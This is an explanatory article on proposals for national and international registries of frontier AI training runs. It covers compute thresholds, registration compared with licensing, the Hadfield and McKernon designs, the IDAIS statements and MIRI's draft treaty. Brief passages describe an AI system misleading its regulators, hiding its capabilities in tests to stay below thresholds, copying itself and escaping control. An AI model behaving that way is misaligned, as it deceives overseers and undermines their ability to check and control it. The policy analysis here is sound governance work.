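# Proposals for an International Registry of Frontier AI Training Runs

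## What would an international registry of AI training runs be?

An international registry of AI training runs would be an official record, shared or jointly checked by several states, of the large computations that produce the most capable AI models. Since 2023, scientists, think tanks and the drafters of model treaties have proposed different versions. Some want an international organisation to hold a central list. Others want each national government to keep its own list and an outside body to inspect how well it does so.

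No such registry appears to be operating in late 2026, although governments do keep other kinds of AI registers. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing procedure by the end of 2025. That procedure covers services offered in China, so the filings would not be expected to include training runs that never led to a Chinese service. The EU's AI Act provides for a cross-border database, but *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes it as mainly a contact directory for "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies by their use in fields such as policing or education. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by a panel of independent scientists, mentions an international system for sharing information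 about the development of highly capable models only as something under discussion. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers two meetings where states might negotiate a registry: a G7 summit with AI executives at the leaders' table, and the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance, to which all 193 member states were invited. Two governments could also have a confidential exchange that outsiders don't know about.

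### Training runs and how to measure them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a model that was one three years ago may no longer be one. Every such model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is a computation that sets or changes them. The biggest run is usually the first, called pre-training, in which the developer fits the parameters to an enormous body of text and other data. The developer then adjusts the result with smaller runs, called post-training.

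Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which is simply a count of arithmetic steps. FLOP/s is the rate per second. Suppose a developer has 50,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, gets 40 per cent of that capacity in practice, and keeps the chips busy for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The sum is:

50,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

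This imaginary run is large enough to matter to a regulator. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26, according to the review of treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The imaginary run would pass the EU threshold on its sixth day and the US one on its 58th. Most of the treaty proposals in the review set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and the same chips would reach 10^21 in fifty seconds. The choice of threshold therefore largely determines how many runs a registry would list.

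Governments worry about what a model can do, which the number of arithmetic steps used in training measures only indirectly. But a developer can estimate that number before the run begins, when there is no model to test. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, which is why Scholefield and colleagues treat a threshold as a first filter for models that may turn out to be risky. The hardware is also hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large clusters of chips are physical and countable, and that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

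A computation threshold is a crude filter, and it will probably become cruder. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so models below a fixed threshold will gradually become more capable. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only pre-training or to include post-training and the computation used to run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the size of a run as a proxy for danger for now but predicts that it will not remain sufficient.

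### Registration and its neighbours

Registration, notification and licensing impose quite different requirements on a developer, although people often speak of them as if they were the same. Safety evaluation and incident reporting, which often appear in the same proposals, impose different requirements again.

Under a duty of one-off notification, the developer of the imaginary run would write to the authorities shortly before the run started, give its name and the expected size of the run, and have no further duty. Registration might begin with the same message, but the message would open an entry in a record that somebody maintains, and the developer would have to keep the entry accurate. If the run stopped on day 40 or continued to day 150, the developer would have to update the entry. In the national registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would confirm or correct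 their entries twice a year.

Their design covers models and requires an entry only before public release, so the imaginary run would not appear in it until the 100 days were over and the developer was ready to release the model. A registry of training runs would create the entry earlier. This would give governments more time, but the first version of each entry would be less reliable, since a developer cannot report capabilities or final computation figures for a model it is still training.

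Under licensing, a developer would have to apply for permission and wait for an official's approval before starting a training run, and the official could refuse or later withdraw permission. McKernon and colleagues leave licensing out of their registry because they think AI safety standards are still too immature for officials to judge applications against them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) similarly presents registration as a first step that licensing might or might not follow.

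In practice, the difference between registration and licensing is smaller than it sounds. Hadfield and her co-authors would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would remove developers from the registry for deceptive disclosures. For a developer, removal has much the same effect as losing a licence. But a registrar only has to decide whether the disclosure is complete and honest, while a licensing authority has to decide whether the project is safe enough to go ahead, which is far harder to know.

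Safety evaluation would require the developer to test the model itself, or let outsiders test it, for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone build a weapon. This could happen at intervals during the 100 days and afterwards. A registry can also store test results without requiring the tests. McKernon and colleagues recommend this approach, with developers sharing whatever evaluations they had already done. This limited requirement is reasonable because evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as cited by Scholefield and colleagues.

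Incident reporting requires a developer to report only when something goes wrong. If thieves copied the parameters on day 70, or a customer later used the finished model in an attack, the developer would have to report it. If nothing happened, the authorities might never learn anything about the run through incident reporting. Incident reports and registry entries are most useful together, because an official who receives a report can check the registry to see which model it concerns and who is responsible for that model.

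### Who would report to whom

The possible arrangements differ in who submits information and who receives it. Here, a filing is what a company submits to a government. A declaration is what a state submits to an international body or to other states. A direct report is what a company submits to an international body without going through a government.

In the most familiar arrangement, a developer would file with a national authority, and the state would then prepare a declaration for the international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, has the main parts of this structure. Each state would answer for its own training runs and those of any entity in its jurisdiction, and a treaty organisation called the Coalition Technical Body would pass on information about declared runs. The draft also goes well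 beyond registration, banning runs above a certain size and requiring inspectors to approve smaller ones.

A direct report would go from the developer to the international body without passing through a national authority, which could summarise it or hold parts of it back. The UN Scientific Advisory Board allows for this by suggesting that developers notify either their host government or "a designated international body" before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would then check that the notification exists before granting access to the chips.

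The remaining possibility is for governments to keep their own registries and for an international body to audit them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, has argued for a similar arrangement. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for domestic registration of models and training runs, and would make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its regulation. After a later meeting in Venice, the group proposed an international body that would ensure that states adopt model registration and other safety measures (Gardels reproduces the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Under jurisdictional certification, the international body audits and certifies a state's regulation, and the state remains responsible for individual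 companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related plan, in which an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor domestic regimes.

An audited set of national registries is only loosely an international registry. The auditors could report that a country keeps a sound record without knowing how many large runs were under way worldwide that month. To find out, they would need the right to see individual entries and combine them with entries from other countries. Intermediate arrangements are also possible. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries might recognise each other's registrations, so that a developer would fill in one form for several jurisdictions, and that different nations might eventually adopt the same registry.

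### What a registry would be for

The most obvious purpose of a registry is to let governments see what AI companies are building. In their 2023 proposal, Hadfield and her co-authors complained that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about their models. Registration would make disclosure mandatory. A national registry gives this visibility to the government that runs it, and the IDAIS statement refers to visibility into the most advanced AI within a government's own borders. An international registry would add training runs abroad.

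A registry is also supposed to help governments stop dangerous models. The list can't do this alone, but officials can use it to find out whom to contact, and other rules can make registration a condition. If the imaginary developer rented its 50,000 chips, a government could require the chips' owner to ask for proof of registration and refuse access without it. If the developer wanted to sell the model, the government could require customers to ask for the same proof before buying. A developer that owned its chips and kept the model for itself would avoid both checks, so the government would need inspectors or direct power over the data centre.

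Neither purpose strictly requires an international body, at least for a country with frontier developers of its own. The case for an international registry rests more on relations between states. Governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board fears an arms race in which each side acts on guesses about the other. States could remove some of this guesswork if they could show one another what they were training and that they were keeping to an agreement. But the Board warns that even basic facts, such as a cluster's location or capacity, can reveal strategically sensitive information. The states with the most to declare may therefore have the strongest reasons to disclose little. Entries also build confidence only if rivals believe them, which is why the Board insists that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

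A registry could give inspectors a starting point for verification. It is very hard to prove directly that a forbidden training run did not happen. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early technical paper on checking rules for large-scale training, proposes proving it partly by showing which other runs did happen. The owner of the imaginary cluster declares one run of 100 days. If inspectors can confirm that run, they know what the chips were doing for those 100 days. The other 265 days of the year would leave room for two more runs of the same size, so the owner has to account for that time as well, with further training runs or the ordinary work of serving customers. Without a declaration, inspectors would have to reconstruct the whole year from nothing. The method works only on chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss a second, undeclared cluster.

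## What were national registries of frontier models meant to do?

In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that governments set up national registries for models above a threshold of size and capability. They placed the threshold near and slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available, so a registry would have started almost empty and filled up with the next generation of models. Hadfield (2026) later explained in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that they set the threshold where governments' knowledge ended and did not claim to know where models become dangerous. They expected the threshold to move as the technology advanced.

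Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. In the United States, this office might be in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The model itself and the training data files would stay with the developer. Only governments would see the disclosures, whereas the draft EU law of the time would have put details of such models in a public database.

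The ban on deploying or using an unregistered model would apply to customers as well as developers. Hadfield compares this to the requirement that banks check that a business is registered before opening an account for it. Customers would do much of the enforcement, and a foreign developer would have to register before selling in the country. Hadfield and colleagues also expected the rule to expose developers who tried to avoid it, so that law enforcement could scrutinize them. But a developer that avoids the rule does not appear in the registry, so officials would have to learn about its model another way.

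The proposal urges countries in general to start immediately. Each country would run its own registry, however, and the proposal includes neither an international body nor an exchange of entries. A government would learn about foreign models mainly when their developers wanted to sell in its market.

### The 2024 design

The 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues, one of whom is Hadfield, works the idea out in detail. A model would qualify for the registry if it met any one of four conditions:

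- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are small units of data such as a word or letter;
- it has at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning parameters that it uses at one time while running;
- its training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has proved able to make dangerous work in that field easier.

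The high-risk subjects include nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself. These example numbers were chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. The imaginary run in the previous section, at 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, would meet the first condition. Training a specialised biology model on the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in less than an hour and a half.

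Developers often release many versions of one model. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer register a "family" of models and describe only its most capable members. The developer would have to make a full new submission if a version exceeded the previous best by about 20 per cent in size, computation, data or certain dangerous abilities. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name.

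| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address and emergency contact |
| Size and computation | Total and active parameters; FLOP used in the first training run and all later ones |
| Training data | Number of tokens and broad types, such as text, images or biological data |
| Architecture | General design, number and kinds of layers, important innovations |
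| Hardware | Combined FLOP/s of the computing clusters; name of any cloud provider |
| Security | Measures that protect the parameters, data and source code |
| Testing | Methods and results of any evaluations already carried out |
| Use and openness | Main purposes, licence, and which parts of the model are public |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches after release and what would trigger a response |

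Most of the omissions are details that companies would fight hardest to keep secret. The report's summary includes the sources of training data, but the detailed recommendation covers only amounts and types, because naming sources could expose developers to lawsuits. The report also leaves out the location of data centres, which could help saboteurs or spies. It calls for the figure for training computation to be within 10 per cent of an independent assessment, but it leaves government audits for the future, and without an audit it is hard to see who would make that assessment.

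Approved officials would have access to the entries, while the public could only look up whether a particular model was on the register. The design relies on customers using this lookup. Businesses that used an unregistered model would face fines. So would developers that failed to register, whose fines might be a percentage of annual turnover. According to the proposal, the rule would probably work best between businesses, since prosecuting every individual user would waste public money.

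Much of the argument rests on registries in other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of food facilities, medicines and medical devices. EU law requires chemical companies to register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens must register and state who has access to them. If governments can require this of chemical companies, they can reasonably require it of AI companies. But these examples support a registry in general better than they support one with limited powers. Chemical companies must also supply safety data and get special authorisation for the most worrying substances, and officials inspect the pathogen laboratories and run background checks on key staff. McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave such powers out of their design.

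### Models that developers never release

Since the duty to register begins at public deployment, a company could train a model far above every threshold, use it internally for a year and never register it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can cause harm before release, for example if its developers lose control of it during testing or someone steals its parameters. They still prefer to wait until deployment, because developers train many models they never release, so earlier registration would create more work for everyone, and because public access greatly increases the number of people who could misuse a model. In the long term they want governments to have insight into models during development, but they think this would take far more government infrastructure and cooperation from companies.

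This explains why the gap would be expensive to close, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless. The report's own precedents suggest that it isn't. Companies must register pesticides before manufacturing, nuclear facilities from the design phase, and new drugs with the FDA before clinical trials. The report concludes from these cases that registration should come before a product can harm the public. If a model can cause harm during testing, registering it at release is too late by that standard.

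Enforcement has the same weakness, because customers can't check a model that nobody sells. An existing entry might give officials some warning, since developers would report the combined speed of their clusters and, preferably, any large increase in it. Officials could then estimate what a company could train next, but they would not know whether it had done so. A company that had never released a qualifying model would not be in the registry at all.

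Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops held in the summer of 2023, describe a registry that could cover "planned or completed" systems. This small change in wording would help because the duty to register would no longer depend on release. Hadfield still treats purely internal use as an unresolved question of legal design in her 2026 version.

### Objections and replies

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of the objections to national registration. Cuéllar co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 proposal. The paper warns that heavy requirements would concentrate AI development in large organisations, and that a broad rule could overwhelm the regulator. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000 of them at the time. These concerns barely apply to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which only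 a handful of companies could reach in 2024. Hadfield adds that a company ought to know such basic facts about its own model anyway. The concerns apply more to the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for high-risk subjects, which could cover much smaller developers.

Companies might also move to countries with lighter rules, a risk raised in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper on wider safety requirements. A registry tied to sales is less exposed to this problem than a rule about where training takes place, because a company that moved abroad would still have to register to keep its customers.

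A high threshold keeps the burden low, but Guha and colleagues object that it may miss capable smaller models as algorithms improve. That would be a serious flaw if the registry were meant to find dangerous models, but Hadfield answers that it is meant to find unfamiliar ones. Toner and Fist likewise prefer a definition that moves with the frontier to one based on risk. Hadfield's answer holds only while new capabilities appear first in the largest training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that larger pre-training runs are ceasing to be the main route to more advanced AI, which would undermine rules that depend on their scale. McKernon and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they also count later training.

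The fear that registration will lead to licensing is reasonable. McKernon and colleagues list licensing, mandatory off-switches and limits on access to the most powerful models among the things a registry would make possible. They deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that governments should add rules only when evidence shows a need. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for a federal agency to oversee and approve frontier models, uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A government with a registry would already know many of the companies it would need to license.

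Hadfield moves closer to licensing in her 2026 article. She would let officials suspend a model's registration if they discovered serious enough risks, and software might check the registration every time a customer used the model. Officials would have to judge whether the model was safe, not only whether its developer had been honest. Unlike under a licensing system, developers would still not need permission before release. But Guha and colleagues note that some official "registration" is already licensing in practice, such as American pesticide registration, in which officials weigh costs and benefits before approving a product. McKernon and colleagues cite the same system as a precedent.

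Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, fit the scheme badly. A company can cut off access to an ordinary commercial model if officials find a danger in it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once other people have copied it. Suspending its registration would stop only the users who obey the law. McKernon and colleagues would at least make developers state which parts of a model are public. They lean towards stricter rules for open models, but accept that experts disagree. Guha and colleagues worry instead that a registry could discourage researchers from working on open models, which are the source of much of what outsiders know about large models, and so leave governments knowing less. The high threshold protects most researchers for now. It is less clear whether it protects a small company that adapts a qualifying open-weight model. The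 computation figure includes the original training, so on a strict reading the company would have to register the model even though another developer did most of the work.

Governments might also collect this information and fail to use it. Guha and colleagues describe a US rule requiring clinical trial sponsors to record their results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting requirements. Penalties could run to thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided punishing anyone. Relying on customers would solve only part of this problem, because a customer can see that a model is registered but can't tell whether the entry is true. Checking a developer's claims may take a detailed audit.

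Guha and colleagues do cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements came in. Toner and Fist agree that government agencies lacked AI expertise, but they see this as a reason to start with a registry, since the office running it could gradually build that expertise. But Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research as the Guha article, warns that many problems with licensing, which would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, also affect registration. The agency would also have to protect its files. McKernon and colleagues point to the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records.

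### What became of the idea

Parts of the proposals entered law, mostly as reporting duties. The US executive order of 2023 required developers to notify the government of models above its compute threshold. It also covered planned training, which the 2024 design would leave out. A later administration rescinded the order. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their architecture and number of parameters. Neither the order nor the Act's rules for general-purpose models seems to include a general ban on using unregistered models, although both proposals relied on such a ban for enforcement. Hadfield wrote in February 2026 that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large frontier developers to file with the state, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Federal policy has moved towards voluntary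 measures. According to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to share models with federal evaluators and provides that it may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

Hadfield's 2026 article repeats the original proposal with few changes, but other recent authors take different approaches. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on private governance of AI development. Caputo wants more transparency from developers but would look for technical bottlenecks other than the scale of pre-training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating particular models. Such rules could cover a company's work on models it never releases.

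## What have the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked governments to register?

Hadfield and colleagues addressed their 2023 proposal to individual governments. Three months later, Chinese and Western scientists also proposed registration in a joint statement, the first from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The series has now produced five statements. The scientists asked national governments to keep registries, rather than asking for a single international one. From September 2024, they also wanted an international body to make sure that governments kept them.

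### The scientists and their statements

Four people founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

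FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised the first meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation. Its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), listed informing "intergovernmental processes" among the meeting's purposes. The participants met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They published their statement on 31 October, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists later meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

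IDAIS's record of its first four meetings, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists 19 signatories for 2023 and about 30 each for Venice and Shanghai. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined in Beijing, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. Some signatories work for companies that might have to register. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese developers, signed in Beijing, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Two of the three people behind the 2023 registry proposal have also signed IDAIS statements. Hadfield signed all four, and Cuéllar signed the Venice one.

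The signatures do not commit the signatories' governments or employers. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives advice on running such meetings, drawing partly on research into track II diplomacy, or unofficial talks between people who are not negotiating for their governments. Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum. Track II meetings can give officials ideas and let experts from rival countries find out where they agree, but the results have no legal force.

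Small differences in wording between the statements may mean less than they would in a treaty, because the scientists don't draft as precisely as treaty lawyers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in English and in its official Chinese translation. The English version warns that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, but the Chinese version gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

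### From models to training runs and back

Registration changed considerably between the first three statements and then disappeared from view.

| Meeting | What governments would register | Threshold for registration | International element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Creation, sale or use of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | Capability | A "coordination process" |
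| Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs | Computation or capability | An audit of each country's rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | Models | None given | A body that ensures states adopt registration |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Nothing mentioned in the organisers' summary | None mentioned | A body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Nothing | None | Cooperation among leading AI states, with no new body |

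The first statement closely resembles the proposal that Hadfield and colleagues had published that July. IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks", and extended the duty to people who use a model as well as those who make it. Hadfield signed the statement, which suggests that the resemblance is not a coincidence, although the statement doesn't credit her.

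The scientists included the creation of models, whereas the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues would require registration only at public release. Their proposal would therefore also cover a model that a company builds and keeps for itself. The capability threshold makes this hard to apply because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer might finish a training run, test the model, and only then discover that it should have registered.

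The clause on open-source copies and derivatives has a sensible purpose, since a copy is as capable as the original and a government that knows only about the original knows little about who is running the model. But read literally, the clause would require everyone who downloads a qualifying model to register their copy, and everyone who adapts one to register the new version. The regulator would then have far more entries than it could handle, which is the problem Guha and colleagues warned of. The Beijing and Venice statements do not repeat the clause.

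In Beijing, the scientists added training runs to the list of what governments should register, and computation to the threshold for registration. A computation threshold suits training runs because officials can apply it before a run starts. Since the threshold was "compute or capability", officials could also require registration of a smaller model that turned out to be unexpectedly powerful. The Beijing statement is the only one from IDAIS known to ask outright for the registration of training runs.

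In 2023, the purpose of registration was visibility. In Beijing, IDAIS also wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", because registration was part of the plan for enforcing a set of red lines. These red lines were the main subject of the Beijing statement. They were things that no AI system should do or be able to do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone design weapons of mass destruction.

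One of the red lines also supports using computation as a threshold, although the scientists don't make the connection. They wanted no AI system to be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other lines. A model that could do this might appear less capable in tests than it was, and so stay below a capability threshold, but it could not change how many chips had trained it or how long they had run.

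Six months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice participants returned to "model registration" but gave no threshold for it. They did propose "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line, but these would determine how much safety evidence a developer must provide, not which models must be registered.

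It is unclear whether the scientists deliberately dropped training runs. Many of the same people signed in Beijing and Venice, and "model registration" may have been shorthand for the earlier request. But the Venice text is much longer than the Beijing one and covers other subjects in detail, so the scientists had room to mention training runs if they considered them essential.

### The international part

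In 2023 the scientists devoted a single sentence to international action, asking for a coordination process for advanced AI. They put registration in a separate passage that begins "In domestic regulation". Governments would have coordinated their efforts to prevent the worst outcomes, but nothing in the text suggests that they would have shared their registers.

The Beijing statement gave outsiders a role through the audit that would measure a country's regulation against global standards and decide its access to global markets. A registry would be an obvious thing for the auditors to check, but the statement doesn't specify whether they would. The standards are "globally aligned requirements" to prevent systems from crossing red lines, and the scientists called for registration separately, two sentences earlier. The statement also doesn't name the auditor.

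The Venice proposal is more developed. Each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would then meet and commit to emergency measures, including model registration, disclosures and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that would trigger a response). An international body would bring the authorities together and "ensure states adopt and implement" the measures.

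The word "ensure" is stronger than the powers behind it. In Beijing the scientists had written that market access *should* depend on meeting global standards, but in Venice they wrote that states *can* use it as an incentive. They tied that incentive to verifying a different measure, the Safety Assurance Framework, which would require developers to make a convincing case that a model is safe before deploying it. A state that signed up to registration and then neglected it might therefore face no penalty.

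The Venice statement mentions training runs again near its end, in a passage about research. The scientists wanted new verification methods that would protect confidential information. These might combine independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. States would first use the methods to check developers' claims about their own models, and might later use them to verify one another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs".

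This is the closest the scientists come to proposing an international registry of training runs. To check another state's declaration, a state would have to receive it or be able to consult it somewhere, and states that regularly exchanged declarations would soon have a shared record, whether or not they called it a registry. But the sentence is about what verification technology may one day make possible. In the statement, the scientists neither ask states to make these declarations nor say how large a "significant" run would be.

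### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. According to the organisers' summary, the participants asked that developers be required to provide assurance that their systems are safe, that states agree on verifiable red lines with the support of an international body, and that researchers work on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, gives the same list in its *Special Edition*, a newsletter published after the meeting.

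Neither summary of the Shanghai statement mentions registration. The statement could still refer to it in passing, since the organisers' summaries of the Beijing and Venice meetings also omit registration, even though the scientists asked for it both times. But it was evidently not one of the main requests in Shanghai, and the emphasis had shifted. Concordia AI describes the new red lines as behavioural, so compliance would depend on what a model does when tested. Inspectors would still need to know which models exist, and a registry would be one way to find out.

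In London in April 2026, the scientists focused more narrowly on cyberattacks and did not ask for registration. They expected people with very limited resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and similar dangers in biology to follow. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They considered voluntary commitments insufficient, so they proposed a "legal compact" to make this binding.

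The London statement probably omits registration because it is mostly about criminals and terrorists who misuse models that others have trained. A registry of training runs would not identify these people, but checking users' identities might, and the scientists did ask developers to do that. They also described their measures against cyberattacks as illustrative, so the omission does not show that they rejected registration.

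The London proposals would still give governments some of the same information, because a developer that must submit a model for testing before release reveals that the model exists. But the government may learn nothing about a model the developer never releases. McKernon and colleagues left the same gap in their registry. The 2023 statement would have closed it by including the word "creation".

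### Did the scientists call for an international registry?

The scientists did not ask for a central international registry in Oxford, Beijing, London or Venice, though the Venice text is compatible with one. In Oxford and Beijing, they explicitly asked for domestic registration. The Venice text best supports an international reading because an international body would oversee registration and states might eventually verify each other's declarations. Its word "disclosures" could also mean that national authorities would pass information to one another. But the word could instead mean disclosure by a company to its own government, which is how Hadfield and colleagues used it, and domestic authorities are the ones that promise to implement registration.

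A government following the advice would have to settle most of the design itself. None of the first three statements gives a numerical threshold for registration. Suppose one country sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and another at 10^26. The imaginary cluster of 50,000 chips would complete a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Only the first country would register this run, yet both could claim to have done what the scientists asked for in Beijing. An auditor would need a common threshold to say which had fallen short.

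The scientists also left open what an entry should contain. In 2023 they said that developers should give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how systems would behave, but they didn't say whether this information belonged in the register. They also didn't specify who besides the government could read an entry, whether developers should register a training run before or after it took place, or whether governments would have to register models they built themselves. The last omission matters because the training run that most worries a state may be one that a rival conducts in secret for its own military.

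Such vagueness is normal in a text that a few dozen people agree on over two or three days, and some might not have signed if it had set a specific threshold. The statements are good evidence that prominent scientists in both China and the West supported registration in principle, but because they are vague, they are no evidence that these scientists would agree on the same registry.

### How officials and critics responded

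Most of what is known about the official response comes from the organisers. IDAIS says that after the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". In its account, IDAIS doesn't name the officials or mention registration. In Venice the scientists presented their proposals to policymakers, and in Shanghai they again met senior Chinese officials, along with executives of Chinese technology companies. Hinton also met separately with Shanghai's party secretary, who is a member of the Politburo, and with a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI reports that AI safety was on the agenda but that it isn't clear from the official accounts which risks they discussed.

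The press concentrated on the red lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* and DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* both put them in the headline. DailyAI was more sceptical, calling them a "wish list" and questioning whether they were realistic. That doubt is fair, but it applies less to registration, which only requires a government to collect information within its own borders. Registration seems to have attracted little public criticism in this context, perhaps because few people noticed it.

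The statements have had some influence on discussion. ITU cites the Oxford and Beijing texts in its report, and Concordia AI referred to the Beijing red lines at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 governments and the EU agreed there to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models and compatible systems of safety testing. The thresholds resemble the red lines, but many people were proposing similar ideas by then, so governments may not have taken them from IDAIS. Agreeing on a threshold for unacceptable risk also does not create a duty to register.

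China is a better test of the scientists' influence, since they had the most direct access to officials there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank whose president is Cuéllar, warned that although Chinese leaders had expressed concern about AI safety, their immediate priority was innovation and economic growth. It suggested watching the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 for concrete commitments. The conference opened the day after the fourth dialogue ended.

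China's premier gave the conference's opening speech and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The conference issued an action plan that included shared platforms for safety testing and a system for exchanging information about threats, and five more companies joined the 17 that had already signed voluntary safety commitments. But Concordia AI notes that the plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry it out. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety measures does not include registering models or training runs.

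## What do draft treaties say about reporting training runs?

The IDAIS scientists asked for registration without specifying the threshold, the deadline or the contents of an entry, all of which a treaty has to define. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation whose researchers think that an AI far more capable than humans could escape control and kill everyone. They want states to ban the development of such an AI, for decades if necessary, and to use reporting to enforce the ban.

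MIRI has published two versions of its draft treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from November 2025, contains the other version. In both, MIRI presents the text as an illustration and the numbers as guesses, and leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written yet.

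### Article IV: training runs

Under Article IV of the web draft, states would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. They would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before the runs began. Developers could carry out smaller runs without telling the agency.

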